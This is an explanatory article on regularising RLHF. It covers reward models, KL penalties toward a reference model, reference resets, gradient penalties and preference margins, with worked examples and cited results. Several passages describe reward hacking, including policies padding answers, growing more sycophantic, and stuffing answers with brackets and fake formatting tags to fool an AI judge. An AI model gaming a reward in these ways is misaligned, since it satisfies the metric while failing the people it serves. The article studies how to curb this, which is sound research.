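# Regularisation methods for keeping reward-optimised language models near human feedback

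## Training on a stand-in for human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. People compare a modest number of the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores more highly. Regularisation here means adding terms to the training objective to stop the predicted score from rising while the answers get worse.

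### From comparisons to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and in this role researchers call it the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe, used to build InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the policy learned to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This supervised step produced a model that answered passably. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single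 number for an answer. Finally, the policy generated answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation shifted probability towards the answers with high scores.

Labellers compare answers instead of grading them because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

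To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the gap:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two answers score 2.39 and 1.00, the gap is 1.39. Since σ(1.39) is 0.80, the model predicts that 80 per cent of judgements will favour the higher-scoring answer. Doubling the gap to 2.78 raises that prediction to 94 per cent, and no finite gap raises it to 100 per cent. When the gap is zero, the model predicts an even split.

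Training uses the rule in reverse, inferring scores from the labellers' choices. For each labelled pair the loss is −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), which is small when the reward model already scores the preferred answer well above the other. With the gap of 1.39 the loss is 0.22. Had the labeller chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.61, and the update would push the two scores strongly towards each other. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose the average score of the contractors' own written answers as the zero point.

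### Few labels, many answers

A single human comparison is cheap, but reinforcement learning generates answers faster than any annotation team can judge them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, puts the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human judgements for their summarisation models, then trained the policy on two million generated answers. At Skywork's rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, comparing two million answers in pairs would take six to ten years.

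Quality control makes each label more expensive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset that covers programming, science and several languages, required three to five independent annotators per sample and excluded samples on which even the three closest judgements were far apart. Annotators who compare programs must also be able to read code, so fewer people qualify. Even comparing short summaries of Reddit posts took thousands of labeller hours in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

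Developers therefore train the policy on the reward model's score (the proxy reward) instead of what people actually want (the true reward). Nobody can observe the true reward during training. It also cannot be written as a loss function, which is why Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes even the preference data as a proxy. Large datasets can be even further removed from human judgement. For example, the Skywork pipeline used full human verification for fewer than 500,000 pairs and curated tens of millions more automatically.

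A reward model can be quite accurate on average and still fail on the answers produced during reinforcement learning, because its labelled pairs come mostly from the policy as it stood before that training changed it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this problem as distribution shift. They argue that, unless the network can reproduce human judgement exactly, the reward model that best fits human choices among the old answers generally differs from the one that best fits choices among the new answers once the policy has changed. No number of further labels on the old answers removes this difference. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't reveal it either, since those pairs normally come from the old answers too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines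 this mismatch as the reward-model generalisation gap.

Fresh labels help, at least on harder tasks. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting judgements on summaries of Reddit posts as the policy changed, labellers preferred the resulting model 71 per cent of the time over one trained on the initial labels alone. On simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style, collecting more labels made no clear difference. Where new labels cost too much, Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old ones and retraining the reward model on them. The weight of each pair is the product of how many times likelier each answer has become under the current policy, so a pair whose answers are both three times as likely as before gets a weight of nine. This makes better use of the labels on answers the current policy is likely to give, but it adds no evidence about answers unlike any in the dataset.

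### Overoptimisation

Answer length is the clearest example of what goes wrong. Labellers often prefer full answers to thin ones, so a reward model trained on their choices gives longer answers higher scores. As the policy is trained, its answers get longer and their scores rise. Readers benefit at first, but later the extra sentences are padding, and the scores keep rising even though readers like the answers less. This later stage, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, is called overoptimisation.

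Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward could be due to longer answers. They sorted answers into bins of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and compared scores within each bin before and after reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements on long answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained once they held length fixed. On a dialogue dataset 27 per cent remained, and on technical questions 53 per cent. When they also balanced the WebGPT training pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. This suggests that the model had learned little besides a preference for length.

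This can lead to overoptimisation but is perhaps not yet overoptimisation, because simulated judges still preferred the trained WebGPT policy to its starting point 58 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues caution, however, that those judges may favour length too.

Some recent reward models penalise long answers, where older ones rewarded them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, lengthening answers from about 171 words to 477 without changing their correctness. Length had a significant effect on the scores of all five. An older model favoured the longer answers, while several recent ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised them, at times enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A policy trained on such scores can exploit the preference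 for short answers instead.

Human ratings provide direct evidence of the fall in true reward. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against one reward model, each optimised more heavily than the last, and asked labellers to judge each policy's summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, human ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

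Human ratings at every stage of many training runs cost too much for finer measurements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, treated its score as the true reward, and trained smaller proxies on comparisons that it had labelled. They optimised against the proxies both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed

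gain = αd − βd²

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty strength of later sections) and d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, a measure of drift. At small d the first term dominates and the true reward improves. The peak comes at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

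Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much drift a given number of labels can support in an idealised case where the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the permitted KL divergence or log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Drift beyond log M is not supported by any human information. Collecting more data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. Their experiments, again with a large reward model in place of people, fit this curve well and clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. A plain log M fits almost as closely in several settings, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

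### What the policy stays near

With labels this limited, the usual response is to make drift costly. Most regularised training has the form

objective = r(y) − λ × penalty

in which the penalty measures departure from something trusted and λ sets how much reward a unit of departure must earn. Suppose one answer scores 3.0 with a penalty of 4.0, and another scores 2.0 with a penalty of 1.0. With λ at 0.5 their totals are 1.0 and 1.5, and training favours the second answer even though its proxy reward is lower. At λ = 0.1 the order reverses.

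The formula allows different choices of the trusted thing. Most work uses a reference model, which is a frozen earlier copy of the policy, and penalises the policy's KL divergence from it. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations used this method as of 2026. The reference model is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, but is sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

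Developers can also use the labelled pairs themselves to regularise training. An added loss can directly raise the probability of the preferred answers, and a margin can train the reward model to score two answers further apart where labellers expressed a stronger preference. The regularising term then depends directly on the labellers' choices and would change if a labeller had picked the other answer.

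A body of good text is another possible anchor. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning made their model worse at some standard language tasks, among them reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They added a term that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary text from its original training data, and ran it alongside the KL penalty:

objective = r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + γ log π(text)

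Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and γ the weight on the text term. Adding the text term greatly reduced the performance losses on those tasks and barely changed labellers' preferences. The term protects general language ability, but ordinary text contains no judgement about which of two answers to a user is better.

The reference model is also only indirectly connected to human feedback. The KL term above uses two models' probabilities and no preference labels, so reversing every label in the dataset would not change the penalty for a given policy and reference model. The penalty is connected to human judgement through the reward model. If the reference model wrote the answers that people compared, a policy close to it produces similar answers, and the reward model's scores for those answers have some basis in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues point out that KL divergence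 is an imprecise measure. A policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

The link weakens further when the reference model did not write the labelled answers. In the WebGPT experiment, Singhal and colleagues used a publicly available reference model whose answers averaged 100 tokens, whereas the answers that people had compared averaged 169. Tripling the penalty weight shortened the trained policy's answers from 230 tokens to 120, below the average for the labelled answers and close to the reference model's. The simulated judges preferred this policy to the one trained with the ordinary penalty only 45 per cent of the time, and about 85 per cent of its much smaller reward gain still came from length.

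## The KL penalty towards a reference model

Training with a KL penalty maximises, on each prompt,

objective = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

E is the average over answers that the policy π produces, and the sum runs over every possible answer. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probability to every answer, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how developers compute the penalty, traces the method to control theory. Ziegler and colleagues adopted it from 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues.

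Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to preserve some variety in the answers and to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were still meaningful. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid.

### The best policy for a given β

The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing the objective by β and collecting everything under one sum gives

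objective/β = −Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) be its actual sum, and let π* be the denominator divided by Z. The objective then becomes

objective = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore largest when the policy equals π*:

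π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless one knows the scale of the rewards. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's answers.

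Suppose the reference model gives a dull answer with probability 0.70, a good one with probability 0.25 and a padded one with probability 0.05. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and −0.5. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 2.38, gives new probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

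| Policy | Dull | Good | Padded | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| β = 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.238 |
| β = 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.225 |
| β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.074 |

The proxy reward rises each time β falls, so a developer could not use it to find the best setting, which is about β = 3.7. The true reward rises slightly until that point, then falls, returning to its starting value by β = 2 and dropping below it after that. At β = 4 the padded answer has already gained a little more probability than the good one, but it does only half as much harm as the good answer does good, so the true reward is still above its starting value. As β falls further, the padded answer's lead grows, because its multiplier is always the cube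 of the good answer's.

The same formula covers any trait of an answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses it to express the change in how often a trait appears as a covariance, computed over the reference model's answers:

change in frequency = Cov(trait, e^(r/β)) / Z

If flattery is more common among the reference model's high-scoring answers than among the rest, training makes it more common, and a smaller β makes the increase larger. The increase is close to zero when the reference model almost always or almost never flatters on a given prompt, because the reward then has hardly any variation to act on.

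*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to bound how often the policy gives answers that exploit an error in the reward. The total probability of these answers under the policy is at most their probability under the reference model plus √(KL/2). In the example, this limits the probability of the padded answer to 0.16 at β = 4 (it reaches 0.09) and to 0.63 at β = 1 (it reaches 0.42). The bound is useful only if the reference model rarely exploits the error and the KL divergence is small. Within that bound, the penalty does not steer the policy towards the good answer over the padded one. If the reward model occasionally makes extreme errors, the policy can get a large proxy reward with no true gain, even at a very small divergence.

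### Estimating the penalty from samples

Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so training programs estimate the divergence from answers sampled from the policy. For one sampled answer the estimate is log π(y) − log π_ref(y), and its average over many samples approaches the KL divergence. Language models write one token at a time, so this log-ratio is a sum over tokens. After the policy has written an answer, both models compute the probability of each token in it, and the program subtracts the logarithms. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the reference model gave it 0.25, the difference is 0.69, and with β = 0.1 the penalty for that token is 0.069. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program applies each token's penalty at that token and adds the reward model's score at the last token.

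Single estimates are noisy. In the example at β = 1, the log-ratio is −0.87 for the dull answer and 2.13 for the padded one, around a true divergence of 0.68. Programs therefore often use one of two alternatives, known as k2 and k3:

k2 = ½ (log[π(y)/π_ref(y)])²

k3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) + log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

| Sampled answer | Probability | Log-ratio | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.29 | −0.87 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
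| Good | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Padded | 0.42 | 2.13 | 2.27 | 1.25 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 1.07 | 0.68 |

k3 has the right average, is never negative and varies much less than the plain log-ratio (a variance of 0.27 against 1.68 here). k2 overstates the divergence. But training follows gradients, and an estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. This matters when a program differentiates the estimate directly as part of the loss, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Reasoning models often use the loss version so as not to penalise long answers, according to Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a study of unstable training in such models. The plain log-ratio is useless there. Its gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, and so it exerts no restraint at all. The gradient of k3 is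 biased too. Only k2, which gets the size of the divergence wrong, gives the correct gradient on average.

A few sampled answers can have very large log-ratios, which makes updates erratic. A common remedy is to clip each log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ, but this understates the penalty where the policy has drifted most. With τ = 1 in the example, clipping reduces the padded answer's log-ratio from 2.13 to 1, and the estimated divergence falls from 0.68 to 0.20.

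Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out how tightly to clip. They bound the gap between the objective measured in training and the one the developer cares about, and the bound has separate terms for sampling, for clipping and for the reward model's errors. The sampling term grows with τ and shrinks as more prompts and answers come in. The clipping term shrinks with τ, but no amount of extra data reduces it. Balancing the two gives a rule for the share of answers to clip:

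share = 2 [√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nK)]

Here n is the number of prompts, K the number of answers per prompt, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. With four answers per prompt and δ = 0.05, the rule clips the most extreme 14 per cent of log-ratios for 1,000 prompts and 4.4 per cent for 10,000. The paper proposing the rule calls it a heuristic when the threshold comes from the same batch of answers, as it normally would.

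The remaining term in their bound multiplies the reward model's error on the labelled answers by a factor that measures how far the policy has moved from those answers. Clipping does not affect this term.

### Setting β

The formula for the best policy describes the trained model only if training reaches that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it does on a task with a known reward, a classifier's judgement of whether a text was positive. They estimated the highest reward attainable at a given KL divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After training on two million continuations, the policy's reward was still well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. The comparison was impractical at larger divergences because the continuations that dominate the best policy appear too rarely in the reference model's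 samples.

They also found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. Their solution was to choose a target divergence and adjust β during training:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, and β rises by 2 per cent. If the policy stays at 15 nats, β doubles in about 35 updates. If the policy is at 9 nats, β falls by 1 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive writing. Ten nats is a large divergence for continuations of about 24 tokens. At that level, a typical answer (by geometric mean) is about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model.

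For summarisation they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used 0.001. These figures cannot be compared directly because the rewards are on different scales. The adjustable β avoids that problem, but someone still has to choose the target KL. This is harder, because a target of 10 nats may lie before or after the point at which true reward peaks.

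### Measuring what the penalty buys

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement of where that peak lies. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies from 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking its own higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve from the one for best-of-n sampling:

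gain = d(a − b log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The whole gain has gone at d = e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far out, or 7.4 times the divergence, against four times for best-of-n sampling. One value of a served for proxies of every size, and b changed smoothly with size, so the curve could predict the peak for a proxy that they had not yet trained against. They offer no theory for the formula, and it cannot hold very near the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

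The best-of-n curve passed a stricter test. The researchers chose its form using samples of up to 1,000 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 answers, about 10 nats.

Proxies of every size needed much the same minimum of about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

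All these reinforcement learning runs had β set to zero. When Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty and varied its strength, the gold reward at a given divergence stayed the same. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at each divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. For the gold reward, adding the penalty was like stopping training early.

Early stopping can help a great deal, as the fall from 0.238 to 0.074 in the worked example shows. But someone has to guess when to stop, and a developer who sets β in advance makes that guess before training starts.

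Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. Their runs without the KL penalty were still constrained, because proximal policy optimisation limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, which also slows the drift from the starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

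Later work mostly agrees with them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β for a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model trained with a different algorithm. A larger β again kept the policy at a lower divergence, but a method that suppressed updates wherever the reward model looked unreliable reached a higher peak in gold reward than any setting of β. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because training with it still maximises a faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies. That seems right about the exact optimum, but it may understate the penalty's effect on the course of training, where the evidence is more mixed.

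### Uneven restraint

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The penalty uses the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages the log-ratio over the policy's own answers. The forward direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often to solve a kind of problem, and training leaves a policy that uses the first method 99.9 per cent of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.69 nats and the forward divergence is 2.8. If the second method becomes a thousand times rarer, the forward divergence rises to 6.2 but the reverse divergence stays at 0.69, because answers that the policy almost never gives contribute little to the reverse average.

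Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without a KL penalty until its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, was about to decline. They then continued training with penalties of different strengths (β), using that checkpoint as the reference model. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while at 1.0 the score stayed flat. After 100 steps, stronger penalties had reduced the reverse divergence drastically but the forward divergence far less, which is consistent with a policy that has narrowed to a few of its old methods. Switching the KL estimator from k3 to k2 did not change the pattern.

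The formula for the best policy does not predict this narrowing. Two correct methods earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and an even split between them stays even at any β. But training on samples does not reach that optimum. One method gets ahead by chance, the policy then samples the other less, and the KL penalty for losing the other entirely is at most 0.69β. The reward in this experiment was correct on every answer, because a program compared the result with the known solution. The model had instead become too specialised in its training problems, so the experiment is better evidence about lost variety than about errors in a proxy reward.

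Forward KL divergence also seems to track how much a model forgets. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which forward divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the loss of earlier skills.

Huang and colleagues propose dropping the penalty and adding the reference model's answers to the training data. Each training group includes one correct answer from the reference model. The update also treats the policy as a blend of itself and the reference model, which allows larger steps on tokens that the reference model favours. The average score on three sets of competition problems rose from 40.6 to 45.8 per cent for the model above, and from 45.6 to 54.3 per cent for a newer model with 8 billion parameters. They selected every checkpoint by its AIME24 score, which inflates the results on that set, but scores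 on the other two sets also improved. With a different base algorithm the gain was only 1.7 points, and scores on general science and knowledge fell slightly. Adding the reference answers alone prevented the collapse but gave a lower peak score, while the blended update alone raised the peak but did not prevent the collapse.

### Near the start or near the present

During training, the policy usually has to stay near two models at once. The KL penalty keeps it near the initial model, π_0. Proximal policy optimisation also keeps each update near the current policy, π_t, by ignoring any further benefit once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. At the beginning, π_t and π_0 are the same model, so both restraints keep the policy near the same place. As π_t moves away from π_0, fewer policies are close to both. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable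 Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that this rules out good policies that could be reached safely.

They replace the two restraints by one weighted penalty:

β [α KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t)]

This is equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a reference model proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α), which lies between the initial model and the current policy and changes as the policy does. As before, the best next policy is this reference model tilted by the reward. In practice, their method samples answers from the current policy and trains the model to imitate them, giving more weight to answers with high rewards and less to those that have become more likely than under the initial model. With α = 0.1, an answer that has become eight times as likely keeps 81 per cent of its weight. With α = 0.5, it would keep 35 per cent.

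With a large language model as judge, ordinary proximal policy optimisation beat the initial model 81 per cent of the time on a helpfulness task, and a version with the double penalty did so 88 per cent of the time. The imitation method averaged 92 per cent over three tasks, against 85 per cent for the best competing algorithm. Nearly all of that lead came from summarisation and helpfulness, and the two methods were level on harmlessness.

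Under this compromise, if the rewards stay fixed and each round reaches its optimum, the policy converges to π_0(y) e^(r(y)/αβ) / Z. This is the ordinary tilt with a penalty strength of αβ instead of β. In the three-answer example, β = 4 and α = 0.5 give the β = 4 policy after the first round, then one equivalent to β = 2.67, and eventually the β = 2 policy, which has a lower true reward. The method therefore still ties the policy to the initial model, but at α = 0.1 the tie is ten times weaker than β alone suggests. At α = 0 there is no tie. In that setting, He and colleagues saw reward hacking, with needlessly long answers, 8 per cent of which never reached an end marker.

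### Resetting the reference model

A simpler way to loosen the constraint is to update the reference model during training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried two versions. The soft version moves the reference model's parameters a fraction of the way towards the policy's at every step. The hard version copies the policy into the reference model every few hundred steps. They applied both mainly to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model but also measures drift from a reference model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, hard resets raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 18.2 to 27.7 per cent.

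Results depend on how often the reference model is reset. In comparisons of Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, a model trained with resets every 512 steps won 47 per cent of the time and lost 42 per cent against one trained with a fixed reference model. A model trained with resets every 64 steps won 30 per cent and lost 60 per cent.

The formula for the optimal policy does not explain why resets help. Each round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), so i rounds multiply them by e^(ir/β) and give the same optimum as a single round with penalty strength β/i. In the worked example, two rounds at β = 4 end exactly at the β = 2 policy, whose true reward is lower. If only the optimum mattered, a developer could get the same result by choosing a smaller β.

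Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained summarisation models against a learned reward model and scored them with a larger gold reward model. No value of β did as well as resets. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62 per cent with an ordinary KL penalty to 78 per cent with resets. Two of the other three models gained 8 and 16 points, and the strongest, already at 82 per cent, gained nothing.

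Their explanation concerns the shape of the reward around the policy. Two nearly identical answers should have nearly the same true reward. If the proxy reward differs sharply between them, it must be wrong about at least one, so a narrow spike in the proxy reward is probably an error. A slight change to the policy's parameters lowers the reward a lot on a spike, but only a little on a broad plateau. After each reset, the gradient (the rate at which expected reward changes with the parameters) first jumped. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region, and the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers fell. The next round therefore started where the reward model was more accurate. Resetting too soon would interrupt this process, which may be one reason the timing matters so much. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues worked with a different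 method and give a different explanation, based on the curvature of the DPO loss.

If flatness is what helps, training can aim for it openly. Ackermann and colleagues drop the KL penalty and subtract the squared length of the gradient:

objective = J − γ ‖∇J‖², where J is the expected proxy reward

To estimate the effect of the gradient penalty, the program computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one setting, this raised the time per update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. On a set of general instructions, a model of 3 billion parameters won 59 per cent of comparisons when trained with the gradient penalty, 53 per cent with a KL penalty, 49 per cent with resets and 44 per cent without regularisation. The order was similar for smaller models, but the gradient penalty led the KL penalty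 by only one or two percentage points.

The theory behind this is less solid than the results. It assumes that answers vary continuously and have a meaningful distance between them, which is not true of text. It also doesn't rule out a broad plateau on which the proxy is wrong, which a reward model that overrates every long answer might have. The two groups also disagree about resets for DPO. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction, and suspect that without a reward model there are no spikes to avoid.

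### Where practice has dropped the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now train without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for such models, removes it on the ground that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. Removing it also saves the memory needed for the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo have dropped it too. The Kimi team kept it for stability.

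These systems train on tasks that a program can check. *DAPO* uses a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise, and avoids reward models because policies learn to exploit them. Comparing an answer with a known solution is just as accurate when the policy writes in a style unlike the initial model's. A reward model learns from labelled answers, so its accuracy depends on the policy continuing to produce similar ones.

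Automatic checking can still fail, because a program can check the wrong thing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied decisions under written policies, where the exact reward for both the decision and its stated reasons was known. A checker that looked only at the decision could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and picked the wrong one 50.4 per cent of the time. A second checker, which roughly tested whether an explanation was sufficient, rewarded padding with extra citations, and training against it lowered the true reward in every repeated run.

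The danger is greater when a model does the checking. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a policy on mathematics problems with different checkers and used GPT-4o to estimate the real accuracy at each checkpoint. With a checking model fine-tuned for the job, real accuracy dropped steeply towards the end of training, with no sign of the drop in the reward. This did not happen with a rule-based checker or a checking model that had not been fine-tuned, although simple patterns in an answer could fool checking models with or without fine-tuning.

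Ackermann and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they changed only the source of the reward. They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first with a program checking the answers and then with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as a judge that could see the correct answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems.

| Regularisation | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
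|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's, so it was sensible to drop the penalty. When an AI judged the answers, the larger model's score fell from 37.5 per cent before training to 1.9 per cent after training without regularisation. In these unregularised runs, the models had learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge marked highly.

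## Margins in the reward model

Many annotators record how much better the preferred answer is, but the plain Bradley–Terry loss treats "significantly better" and "slightly better" as the same label. Adding a margin to the loss uses this information to change the reward model's scores, whereas the KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow those scores.

### Asking for a wider gap

The best-known margin loss comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models of that name. Raters chose between two answers and then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The loss for each pair was

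loss = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l) − m)

where m is the margin and grows with the rating. At a score gap of 1.39 the plain loss is 0.22. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.52, and a margin of 3 to 1.80. Training pushes the two scores apart with a force of σ(m − gap), which at this gap is 0.20 without a margin, 0.40 with m = 1 and 0.83 with m = 3. The margin is a soft target. A smaller gap is allowed but costs more, and the loss keeps falling after the gap has passed m.

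Meta's team tried two sets of margins in its helpfulness reward model and measured how often the model's rankings of held-out pairs matched the raters' rankings.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins (m) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margins (m) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy, no margin (%) | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
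| Accuracy, small margins (%) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Accuracy, large margins (%) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

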